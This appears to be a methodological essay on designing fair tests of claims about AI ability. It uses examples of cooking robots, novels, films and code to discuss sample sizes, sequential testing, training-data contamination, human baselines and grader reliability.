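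An *r* of 0.5 is realistic for some tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analyzed Anthropic models' results on DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct error bar was three times as wide as one that ignored which questions shared a passage. That implies an *r* of about 0.54, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correct error bar was only 10 percent wider. Since the correction varies so much, examiners should estimate *r* from a trial run with other books. They also need plenty of books, because Bowyer and colleagues found that even Miller's correction gives the wrong intervals when there is little data.

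The Metaculus question requires only three kitchens. If success depends mainly on the kitchen, a robot that cooks well in all three has in effect passed three trials, however many dishes it made. The upper limit on its failure rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/3), so its record is compatible with failure in about 63 percent of kitchens. Showing that a robot fails in fewer than one kitchen in ten takes 29 kitchens without a failure, and one dish in each would support that claim better than 100 dishes in each of three. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends varied test items, so that shared quirks have less effect on the result.

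Testing several models on the same prompts can make a result look stronger than it is. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a method for turning ordinary descriptions of engineering systems into a formal modelling language. With repeated correction, it succeeded in all 604 cases, which would put the failure rate below about 0.5 percent if the cases were independent. But each case paired a prompt with one of four models. If all four models received the same prompts, there were only 151 different prompts, and if each prompt is equally easy or hard for every model, the limit rises to about 2 percent.

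Whether repeated trials in one kitchen are useful depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If someone claims that a robot can run one particular restaurant's kitchen, the examiners should test it there repeatedly. If the claim is about kitchens in general, repeating trials in the same one soon stops helping. In Miller's example, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the score by a third, but no amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

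### Stopping early

Few people will pay for a test of 299 dinners. Robotics tests usually have 10 to 60 trials, partly because someone has to reset the scene after each one (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*). Starting with a small test and extending it if the result is disappointing makes the original error rates wrong. For example, a robot that spoils one dish in ten has a 12 percent chance of passing the 20-dish test, which requires 20 perfect dishes. If its makers can repeat the test up to twice after a failure, its chance of passing rises to 32 percent.

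A sequential test avoids this by fixing the stopping rule in advance. The best-known version, from the statistician Abraham Wald, compares two failure rates. Say that the two sides call a robot good if it fails 1 percent of the time and bad if it fails 5 percent of the time, and accept a 5 percent risk of error in each direction. They start with a score of 1 and update it after every dish:

- After a success, they multiply the score by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, since a bad robot is slightly less likely to succeed.
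- After a failure, they multiply it by 0.05/0.01, or 5, since a bad robot is five times as likely to fail.
- They stop and call the robot bad if the score reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), and good if it falls to 1/19.

A robot that never fails a dish passes after 72 dishes. With one failed dish, it needs 112 to pass, and it is rejected if two of its first eight dishes fail. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about 107 dishes for a good robot and 64 for a bad one. A fixed-length test with the same risks of error needs 181 dishes and allows up to four failures.

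This test needs far fewer trials, 72 rather than 299, mainly because the question is easier. Seventy-two trials without a failure rule out a failure rate of 5 percent, but not one of 3 or 4 percent, and a robot in that range could get either verdict. If the two sides disagree about whether the rate is under 1 percent, they need a harder test.

Sequential methods have reduced the number of trials needed in practice. In comparisons of two control programs for the same robot, Snyder and colleagues needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than the best existing methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports reductions of 25 to 35 percent compared with tests of fixed length, and larger ones when graders gave partial credit. Partial credit would suit cooking, since an overcooked omelette is better than none, but the two sides would have to agree on the scale before testing starts. They should also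 set a maximum number of trials. If the evidence is still weak at that point, Snyder and colleagues' test ends without a verdict. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators report how they handled early stopping, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a stop was planned or made because the results looked favorable.

### Cases drawn by lot and cases chosen by an opponent

A failure rate refers to a population of cases, and the calculations above apply only if the organisers draw cases from that population at random. If they draw kitchens by lot from a city's rental listings, they learn the failure rate for rental homes in that city. They also have to decide how to weight the cases. If every new film has the same chance of being drawn, the sample will include many that hardly anyone watches, while weighting by ticket sales will produce mostly blockbusters. A system could easily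 do well on one sample and badly on the other.

A sceptic may prefer to look for the worst cases instead of testing random ones. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) shows what each approach can miss. In its example, a safety program has a fault that can appear only for inputs of 50 or more. Only about one random input in 176 is that large, so a short random test would probably miss the fault. Someone who had read the code could test those inputs directly, but finding the fault would show only that the program can fail, not how often it does.

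If an opponent finds a kitchen where an AI fails, that refutes the claim that the AI can cook in every kitchen. It is only weak evidence against the claim that the AI can cook in nine kitchens out of ten, because that claim allows for some failures and the opponent may have found one of them.

If a good opponent searches hard and finds nothing, that can be better evidence than thousands of random trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for people who try to provoke harmful output from AI models. In one example, a tester would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. When that tester fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much, if unsafe models fail on one prompt in 1,000 and safe ones on one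 in 2,000. Kaur chose these numbers for illustration. If the tester would break safe and unsafe models equally often, neither outcome is evidence about whether the model is safe.

To test the cooking claim, the sceptic should choose only kitchens in which a competent person could cook, which rules out any without a working stove. The two sides could let the sceptic choose five kitchens in addition to those drawn by lot, but they should score those five separately, because including them would make the failure rate meaningless.

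### Who should bear the risk of error

A test can pass a system that fails too often, or reject one that is good enough. For a given number of trials, changing the pass mark makes one error rarer and the other more common.

Whether it is worse to accept a false claim or reject a true one depends on what happens after the test. Carter and Woolson argue that early medical studies can let some bad treatments through, because a larger trial will follow. In their example, up to 31 percent of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, that is enough to justify further study at 90 percent confidence. By the same reasoning, a journalist deciding whether a cooking robot deserves a proper test can be lenient, while a hospital that wants to feed patients with it should be strict. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled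 Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends accepting only a 0.5 percent risk of error for new claims about cause and effect. Applied to the cooking claim, that standard would raise the number of clean dishes required from 299 to 528.

The 299-dish test puts the burden of proof on the optimist, and a robot that spoils two dishes has not passed it. But that doesn't prove the sceptic right, because a robot that spoils exactly 1 percent of dishes would spoil two or more in 80 percent of such tests. To show at 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is above 1 percent, the sceptic needs at least seven spoiled dishes. People who bet on the result need to agree beforehand who gets the money if the robot spoils between one and six.

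## Making sure the material is new to the system

Choosing novels at random doesn't help if the system has already learned about the chosen ones, as it may have learned about *Bleak House* from study guides. The terms of a test therefore have to state how new the material must be, and "new" can mean at least three things.

### Three grades of newness

A film, novel, program or kitchen is *unseen* if the system did not train on it. It is *undiscussed* if the system has not encountered reviews, summaries or arguments about it either. It is *unfamiliar* if it also belongs to a kind unlike anything in the training data, such as a novel in a form that no earlier writer had tried.

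Tests of the film and novel claims need works that nobody has discussed. Someone who has read a plot summary can explain the hero's motives without watching the film, which is presumably why the list that Marcus and Brundage agreed on forbids reviews. Tests of the cooking claim need only kitchens the system hasn't seen, since a cook may use recipes and hardly anyone writes about other people's kitchens. Kitchens drawn from rental listings usually have photographs online, but these don't show which drawer holds the knives. For the code claim, banning discussion would be unfair because human programmers read manuals and textbooks, but the training data should not contain a program that already does what the description specifies.

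None of the four claims strictly needs unfamiliar material. An "arbitrary" kitchen may be a strange one, but a random sample of kitchens will include strange ones about as often as they occur.

Even if a formulaic thriller came out last week and nobody has reviewed it, a system trained on thousands of thrillers can guess that the hero's old mentor is the traitor. Human readers can guess that too. Many novels follow a formula, so excluding them would change the range of books the claim is about. It seems better to keep the thriller and ask questions whose answers can't be guessed from the formula, such as how the hero found out, or why he told his sister first.

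A system asked to reimplement a famous program could copy much of the design. Public code collections contain several C compilers, for example, along with decades of discussion. If a system writes another one in 10,000 lines and it works, the system can evidently produce that much code and make the parts fit together, but this is weaker evidence that it can build what a customer describes. To limit copying, the two sides could change the description in a way that affects the whole program. They might ask for a spreadsheet in which every cell keeps all its past values and a formula can refer to any date.

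### How material gets into training data

The simplest kind of contamination is an exact copy. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got one commercial model to reproduce four books almost in full, including two in copyright. However, most of their attempts to extract eleven copyrighted books from four models recovered 10 percent of the text or less.

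Developers try to remove copies of test items by searching the training data for matching strings of words. This search misses paraphrases, and it misses reviews, which may describe most of a novel's plot without quoting it.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common disguised copies of test items are in training data. They count a training example as a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They call training on such duplicates "soft contamination." They looked for it in Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They searched a 1 percent sample of the text from the main stage of training and everything from the later stages, ranked passages by how similar their meaning was to each test item,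 and had another model judge the closest matches.

Researchers found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of a set of problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. None of the filters that developers describe in their reports removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates when tested.

The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Its accuracy on those puzzles rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent. It rose just as much on the other half, which the model had not been trained on in any form. Accuracy did not improve on a separate set of detective puzzles, so the model seemed to have become better at MuSR without becoming better at detective stories. However, Olmo 3 was close to chance on the detective puzzles throughout, so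 they may just have been too hard to show an improvement. In a more realistic version, the researchers included four rewrites of each puzzle from one half of MuSR in a training set of 10,000 examples. Three different models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than after the same training without the rewrites.

The effect varies. Rewritten logic puzzles from another benchmark barely helped, and one way of rewriting them made the model worse. Rewritten Python exercises also raised the score on a different programming test, from 55 to 67 percent, which looks like ordinary learning. Spiesberger and colleagues also consider the objection that developers may train on every common kind of task and users may not care how shallow the result is, which is a fair point about usefulness. For a test of novel-reading, though, the MuSR result means a new book isn't enough if the questions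 follow a pattern the system has practised, so examiners should vary the types of question as well as the books.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so the two sides can't search it. Several methods look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour instead, usually by checking whether it is suspiciously confident about certain text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten of these methods on models they had contaminated themselves. They trained one model on half the questions from six benchmarks, together with worked answers, which raised its average score by about nine points. The best detector, which needs access to similar training data, could then distinguish a question used in training from one that wasn't 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

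They then gave the model a short round of reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to new problems. This weakened the detectors even when the new problems didn't include any test questions, yet the model still scored five points higher than one that had never seen the test. When the researchers instead contaminated models that could already reason well, as the last step of training, almost all the detectors did about as badly as guessing. The contaminated models had also become more confident about similar questions they had never seen, which left little difference to detect. If a detector finds no contamination, that is therefore poor evidence that a reasoning model hasn't seen a test.

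### Why correct rankings are not enough

Contamination seems to matter much less for comparing models with each other. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, once with the original questions and once with reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Only three of the 188 model-benchmark pairs showed consistent evidence that the model had gained more from contamination than its peers. The method did detect deliberate contamination, as a model that other researchers had trained on a set of maths problems fell 17 places when the problems were reworded. The 47 models are fairly old, though, and the method can't detect inflation that they all share.

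Score inflation matters for the four claims even when all systems share it, because the claims are about an absolute level of ability. Suppose the pass mark for new novels is 90 percent, and two systems that would score 82 and 85 on undiscussed books each gain ten points because the examiners used well-known ones. The better system still comes out ahead, but both pass when both should have failed. The inflation also skews comparisons with people, because readers new to the book get no such help. It does little harm to someone choosing which system to buy, since the ranking is unchanged, but it could wrongly settle a bet on whether AI can "reliably" answer questions about novels.

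### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Material published after training ended | Low: a book or a cinema ticket | The end of training is often uncertain, and copies may have circulated earlier |
| Unpublished material made for the test | High for a novel, prohibitive for a film, low for a program description | Few items, which may not resemble ordinary published work |
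| Sealed test set | Moderate: a trusted person must keep it and run the test | Outsiders can't inspect the questions, and every use exposes them |
| Freshly generated items | Low per item once the method exists | Someone or something has to work out the new answers |
| Closed-book baseline with filtering | Low: an extra run | It removes some kinds of question more than others |

A natural first step is to use recently published material, as in NoCha, a reading test built on recent novels. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) collects new fiction, news, code and scientific papers for each round of a test of how well models predict text. It still doesn't guarantee that the text is new to the models, because information about training dates may be incomplete and a model may have seen another copy. The two sides can avoid part of this problem by using the release date of the exact version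 under test instead of its stated training cutoff, since a model can't have trained on a book that its author began after the model's release.

Unpublished material also removes the doubt about reviews. Some writers have lent researchers unpublished short stories. Nobody will make a mainstream film just for a test, but a studio might agree to lend one before its release. New material is easy to produce for the code claim, because testers only have to write a description of a program.

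Generating new test items works best when a computer can produce the answer key. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues took a published test of reasoning about tax law and changed numbers in the statutes and in the taxpayers' circumstances. A program that already contained the rules worked out the new tax bills. No program can do the same for a novel, so if an examiner edits chapter three so that a different character lies, a person has to reread the book and correct the key.

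Rewording a question can also make it harder. On one of Xiao and Cheng's benchmarks, models that nobody had deliberately contaminated scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions only because the rewording made them harder. An examiner who took that drop as a sign of memorisation would have wrongly concluded that these models had memorised the original questions.

A closed-book baseline is the score a system gets when it is given the questions but not the film or book they are about. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models with only each film's title and year, and they answered about 40 percent of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without the film and guesses the rest, its expected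 score is 0.25 + 0.75*k*, so a score of 40 percent suggests that it could answer about one question in five without guessing.

The researchers then ranked the questions by how many of the three models had answered them correctly. Starting with the questions no model got right, they added questions to the final set until the models' average score on it reached 25 percent. The final set contained 628 of the original 779 questions. Five other models later scored between 20 and 27 percent on it without the films, so the filter worked for them too. A newer model might know more, so the system under test should always get its own closed-book run.

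Filtering changes what a test measures. It removed 39 percent of the questions about how films represent social groups and 24 percent of those about symbolism, but only 13 percent of those about setting. People write more online about what a film means than about its setting. An examiner testing whether a system understands motives could lose many of the best questions this way, and would do better to use a newer film.

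The baseline is especially important when the reference answers are public. In *CineSubBench*, Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026) had models write synopses of films from their subtitles. They used film information from sites such as IMDb when preparing the reference texts for marking. The films date from 1977 to 2026, and a model that remembers an older film's IMDb page might write a good synopsis without following the dialogue.

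A high closed-book score doesn't prove contamination, because the questions may just be easy to guess. Examiners can check this by giving the questions to people who haven't seen the film.

### Web access and used tests

A system with live web access can find the answers during the test, even if its developer carefully cleaned the training data. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with six sets of medical questions. They distinguish search results that only point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both question and answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of questions from medical exams, their main agent found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. On the newer MedXpertQA, the share was about 1 percent. Leaks raised overall scores by up to 4 percent, a modest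 effect, but it could be larger in a film test because a single review may answer half the questions.

Examiners testing the claims about films and novels should turn web search off and log everything the system sends and receives. For the claim about code, they could supply a saved copy of the programming manuals, so that the system can consult them as a programmer normally would but can't download a finished program.

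The gap between the two medical sets also shows the effect of a test's age, although exam questions spread online faster than most. Once a test is published, the next generation of models may be trained on it, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge about their own collection. Even a private set becomes less secure with use, because running it on a commercial system usually means sending the questions to the company's computers. The safest policy is to use each set for one evaluation, publish it so that others can check the marking, and write a new one for the next system.

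### Checking one film or novel

Two opponents could run the following check on a work they have drawn by lot:

1. They fix the version of the system and note its release date. Nobody outside the work's production or publishing team should have had access to the work before then. If the developer changes the system during the test, they start again.
2. Both sides search for earlier forms of the story, such as a novel behind the film, chapters posted online, festival screenings or advance copies. Either side can veto the work by producing a page that gave away the plot before the system's release.
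3. With web search off, they ask the system about the work by title and author. If it knows the ending or the minor characters, they reject the work. If it knows nothing, they carry on, but they don't treat that as proof.
4. For a novel, they can add a quiz that Kordjamshidi and colleagues adapted from earlier research. The system sees an original passage among three reworded versions and a "none of the above" option, and has to pick the original. The examiners vary the position of the right answer, because models tend to favour some positions. They also run the quiz on a manuscript that nobody has published, since a system may recognise an original by its style. A clearly better result on the novel is a reason to reject it.
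5. They keep the questions away from the system until the day of the test. That day they run the closed-book baseline first, in sessions that leave no memory behind, and give the same questions to several people who don't know the work. If the system beats those people by more than a margin fixed beforehand, they reject the work. If the people also do well on a question, they drop that question.
6. They give the system the film or text without its title and credits, and run the real test.

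If a work fails at any step, the next one on the randomly drawn list replaces it. Otherwise, a side that expected a bad result could keep raising objections until it got a film it liked.

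## Human performance as the standard and human judges as the graders

Suppose a novel passes all the checks for newness and a system answers 80 percent of the questions about it correctly. Whether that is a good result depends on how people do on the same questions. If careful readers get 95 percent, the system is missing things they notice. If they get 78 percent, the questions are probably hard or ambiguous, and the system does about as well as they do.

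"Understands" and "competent" have no fixed scale. People mostly use these words about other people, so a test of either needs a human baseline, which is the score of specified people on the same test under stated conditions. A program with even one bug isn't "bug-free", however many bugs human programmers leave in theirs, but a baseline is still useful for code because it shows whether human programmers can meet that standard.

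### Which people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and calculating the share that the system beats. *A Definition of AGI* uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard. Either standard would suit the film and novel claims, because Marcus and Brundage wrote about what would be clear to ordinary people. The code claim needs a baseline from professionals, because most adults can't program. For the cooking claim, the two sides still have to choose between home cooks and paid ones. The words "competent" and "understands" don't imply performance equal to the best person in the field.

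The human baseline can also depend heavily on how researchers combine people's results. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing AI experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and counts the better attempt. If two experts each had an independent 50 percent chance of success, this rule would give a human score of 75 percent. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) collected 20 attempts at each problem and used the 80th-percentile score, because low scores often reflected a lack of effort. This correction may be sensible, but the paper labels the result "human" performance without mentioning the adjustment in the label.

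The official human panel score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, is 100 percent. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* (Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault) points out that this meant only that at least two people had solved each puzzle. On average, participants solved 66 percent of the puzzles they attempted, and they could skip any that looked hard. If ten people each have a two-in-three chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will solve it 99.96 percent of the time, so a panel of quite ordinary people could score 100 percent.

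Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault want test makers to publish the full range of people's scores, or at least scores for two groups at different points in that range. For the cooking claim, the examiners could have home cooks and professionals cook in the same kitchens as the robot. If the robot scores between the two groups, both sides at least know that they disagree about which group it should have to match.

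### Baselines that nobody can repeat

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports that introduced tests of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. About a fifth gave both. Only one report mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Nobody can repeat the original studies from these reports, though the studies themselves may have been careful.

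Human scores can depend heavily on how people are tested. One study tested 153 people on 960 image questions from ten existing tests. People got 67 percent right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81 percent when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On one of the ten tests, the gap between the best and worst viewing conditions was 24 points. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the human score from the brief viewing, but only six beat the score from the unlimited viewing.

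Kang and colleagues recommend using the easier condition as the standard because it is closest to how models take the test. People and models should get the same questions, answer options and scoring. If the answer depends on a small detail, people should be able to zoom in, or researchers should report that the screen limited them. Researchers should also report the viewing time, the number of participants per question and how much they agreed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, adds participants' qualifications and recruitment, the statistical uncertainty and any differences between the human and model tests.

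Human baselines also need to be checked for AI use, because a paid participant can easily put the questions to a chatbot. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology test, paid qualified biologists $200 for each finished task and allowed them five hours. It forbade AI help, took screenshots of the participants' work and compared their submissions with what AI models produced.

### Whether people and machines need the same conditions

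Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI system, because a difference in scores is hard to interpret if the two sides took different tests. In *SciPredict* (2026), which asks for predictions of experimental results, experts answered every question twice, first without background notes and then with them, because the models did too. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same time, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the AI systems, plus 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field.

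People's working conditions matter when a test measures AI against human performance. If the pass mark is "as well as a typical reader", the AI's score is compared with the readers' score, which depends partly on the conditions they worked under. If the pass mark is a fixed number, such as 27 acceptable dinners out of 30, it seems right to judge the AI only by its results, however it produced them, and the test needs people only to taste the food.

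Speed is the easiest case. The claim about novels sets no time limit, so a system should get no extra marks for reading a novel in minutes, and people should have as long as they want. Time does matter in cooking, where a robot that needs five hours to make an omelette isn't competent. Burnell and colleagues suggest measuring speed separately from ability, which works for both tasks. Giving people and machines equal time doesn't achieve much. According to an announcement quoted in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*, OpenAI tested a model on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, just like the students. But a company can run many copies of a model in that time.

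Differences in memory are harder to handle. A system may have the whole text in front of it while it answers, whereas someone who finished the novel last week may have forgotten a minor character's name. The participants in *RAIL* (2026), a test of listening, could hear each clip only once, so their score partly reflects what they could remember. If the claim is about understanding, letting people keep the book open or rewind the film solves this problem. Taking the text away from the system would make the test a worse match for the claim, since reading a novel and answering questions about it doesn't have to mean answering from memory.

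Unequal access can favour people, too. *KnowMe-Bench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked questions about long autobiographical works such as Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. Three experts could consult a reconstructed timeline and the original text. Most of the works were too long for the models, which got either the beginning and the latest part or fragments retrieved by search. On the questions about motives and inner life, the experts scored 83.5 and the best system 22.6. Some of that gap surely comes from the difference in access to the text, but the scores don't show how much.

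The number of attempts caused an argument after the 2025 Olympiad. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl noted that AI models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. She compared this to several students working separately and handing in the best solution. This is a fair objection to the claim that the model beat a student, but a weaker objection to the claim that it can solve the problems, since it picked the solution itself. Outside feedback, such as an examiner hinting that the first answer was wrong, would spoil the result. Human participants should also be free to write several drafts, and they should get the same feedback as the model if it gets any.

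In all these cases, giving people the machine's advantages is better than removing those advantages from the machine. It also makes the human baseline harder to beat, so a sceptic has little reason to object.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which score as well as people, from "human-like" systems, whose errors and uncertainty also resemble people's. The four claims require only human-level performance.

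### Questions with several right answers

In Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", old Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the new Jerusalem. One reader may connect the comparison with her failing health and approaching death, while another may find it gently funny because she inspects heaven as practically as she would any other town. Both readings fit the text, so a grader whose answer key had only one of them would mark a good answer wrong.

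Hershcovich and colleagues use this example in their 2026 proposal for assignments that literary scholars help to write. Their central idea is that scholars can disagree with a reading and still recognise that its author has supported it well. Graders would therefore make three separate judgements:

- whether the answer contains plain errors, such as invented evidence or a remark attributed to the wrong character;
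- how well it connects accurate evidence to its reading, and how it deals with alternatives;
- how plausible the reading is.

Each expert's marks and reasons stay on record, so averaging doesn't hide disagreements. If two readings can't both be true, an expert can divide 100 percent between them. If both can be true, as with Madam Bæk, each gets its own grade.

The graders can also question the system about its answer. The system should change its answer when someone produces a passage that contradicts it, but not merely because someone objects. This seems useful in a test of understanding, since a system that only imitates the language of literary criticism may have trouble distinguishing good objections from bad ones. Nobody has yet shown that the method works. Hershcovich and colleagues say that researchers still have to test whether scholars' judgements of support are reliable enough.

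For a bet, the first two judgements are more useful than the third. The two sides could count an answer as correct if most of the panel finds no plain errors and considers the support adequate, whether or not they agree with the interpretation.

### What each way of marking rewards by mistake

| Method | What it can wrongly reward | What it can wrongly punish |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Guessing, or ruling out badly written options | A good reading that isn't on the list |
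| Reference answers | Using the same words as the key | A correct answer in other words |
| Rubric, a list of points to award marks for | Mentioning every listed point without connecting them | A good point that the rubric's author didn't think of |
| Expert panel | Readings and styles that its members favour | Readings from outside their tradition |
| Model judge | Length, or a style that models like | Answers unlike those it has learned to expect |

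The format of a test can affect people's scores as much as the material does. When Kang and colleagues gave people the original two to five answer options instead of just two, accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. Rubrics can also be too narrow. In *KnowMe-Bench*, an answer to one of the hardest questions gets full marks only if it captures the particular metaphors in the reference answer, so a reader who offers a different but equally good metaphor loses marks.

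Even the key may be wrong. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine tests of social and moral judgement, humour and similar subjects, and people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7 percent of the time. Participants rated "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as fairly supportive, while the key had it as unsupportive. (They answered on a sliding scale instead of choosing an option, which may explain some of the mismatch.)

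*LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) compares several automatic ways of marking answers about books. It uses 138 literary works from the test set of NarrativeQA, an older set of questions with two reference answers each. To repair faults, a language model changed 38 percent of the questions and answers, often only slightly.

Seven AI models answered 500 of the questions, and two of the researchers scored every answer from 1 to 5. The aim was to find which automatic method would rank the models in the same order as the researchers. The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Seven models form 21 pairs, so a tau of 0.69 means two rankings agree on the order of about 18 pairs.

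| Method | Tau, with reference answers only | Tau, with a summary of the book as well |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the key | 0.06 | – |
| ROUGE-L (shared sequences of words) | 0.06 | – |
| METEOR (also accepts synonyms and word forms) | 0.44 | – |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Prometheus 2, a small model trained for marking | 0.45 | 0.69 |

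Exact matching and ROUGE-L were close to useless. The model that ROUGE-L ranked first came last when Prometheus marked a sample of the answers. The judges did better when they had a summary because they could then accept correct answers that weren't in the answer key. But a summary of a few hundred words leaves out most of a novel, so it wouldn't help a judge with a question about a minor scene.

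Bonomo and colleagues recommend model judges with summaries, but their evidence is weaker than it appears in the table because they ranked only seven models. The 95 percent interval is 0.33 to 0.98 for the best result and 0.14 to 0.81 for METEOR.

As with contamination, ranking systems correctly isn't enough to settle the claim about novels. Someone has to mark each answer, and model judges are worse at this than at ranking systems. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of local knowledge, a model judge's scores correlated with people's at above 0.95 for whole systems, but at only about 0.6 to 0.8 for single answers. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern for stories, with weak to moderate agreement on individual stories.

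Some model judges barely distinguish good work from bad. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, asked three models to rate stories on 14 criteria, and one gave 10 out of 10 93 percent of the time. The researchers dropped it, but the remaining two agreed only weakly. A model judge can still grade the obvious cases cheaply. People should grade the rest, along with a random sample of the obvious ones.

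### Measuring the graders' own errors

Human graders make mistakes too, so the protocol should include a way to measure their errors. The first precaution is blind grading, where graders don't know whether a person or a machine did the work. Even with the names removed, graders can recognize the machine's answers if they are all neatly laid out and three times as long. The testers should therefore put every answer into the same format, set a word limit, and ask the graders afterwards to guess which answers came from the machine. If they guess much better than chance, the grading wasn't really blind.

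The organisers can also mix in work whose quality they already know. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2025) shows why this is worth the trouble. When student graders used a complicated scheme for classifying errors, they rated nearly 60 percent of the human translations as no better than the machine ones. With a simpler scheme, in which graders pick the best and worst of several versions, they identified the human translations 80 to 100 percent of the time. (This assumes that the human translations really were better, which will be less safe with newer models.)

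For a novel, the known work should include good answers from people who studied the book and bad ones from people who never opened it. Suppose the panel accepts 90 percent of the good answers and 20 percent of the bad ones. If a share *t* of the system's answers is truly good, the panel will accept

0.9*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*)

of them. A system with 76 percent of its answers accepted therefore has a true share of about 80 percent. The correction works only if the panel treats the machine's answers the way it treats people's, which is one more reason for blind grading.

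Agreement between graders is another check, but the raw percentage can mislead. Say that two graders each mark the same 100 answers:

| | Grader B accepts | Grader B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A accepts | 70 | 10 |
| Grader A rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 answers. But each of them accepts 80 percent of everything, so they would often agree even if they never read a word. By chance alone, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, which makes 68 percent. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieve:

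κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.375 is not impressive. If the graders had each accepted half of the answers and still agreed on 80 percent of them, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.6. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all answers are good, so the organisers should publish the whole table, not just the statistic.

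Graders can also agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the other four, so they clearly weren't random. Yet the experts' ratings hardly predicted them. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on the article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary. A model judge had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, so anyone who says that a model judge "agrees with humans" should specify which humans. Narayanan doesn't know why the two groups differed, but the experts, unlike the crowdworkers, could see each other's first-round scores.

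### The ceiling that disagreement sets

If graders disagree, even a perfect answerer or a perfect judge can't get a perfect score. For ratings, the highest correlation that any judge can expect to reach with a panel's average mark is √α, where α is the reliability of that average. Reliability is roughly the share of the average's variation that comes from real differences between answers and not from the graders' quirks. Narayanan's three experts had a reliability of 0.79 for coherence, so the maximum expected correlation was 0.89. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) gives a way to estimate this maximum when people disagree more about some items than others.

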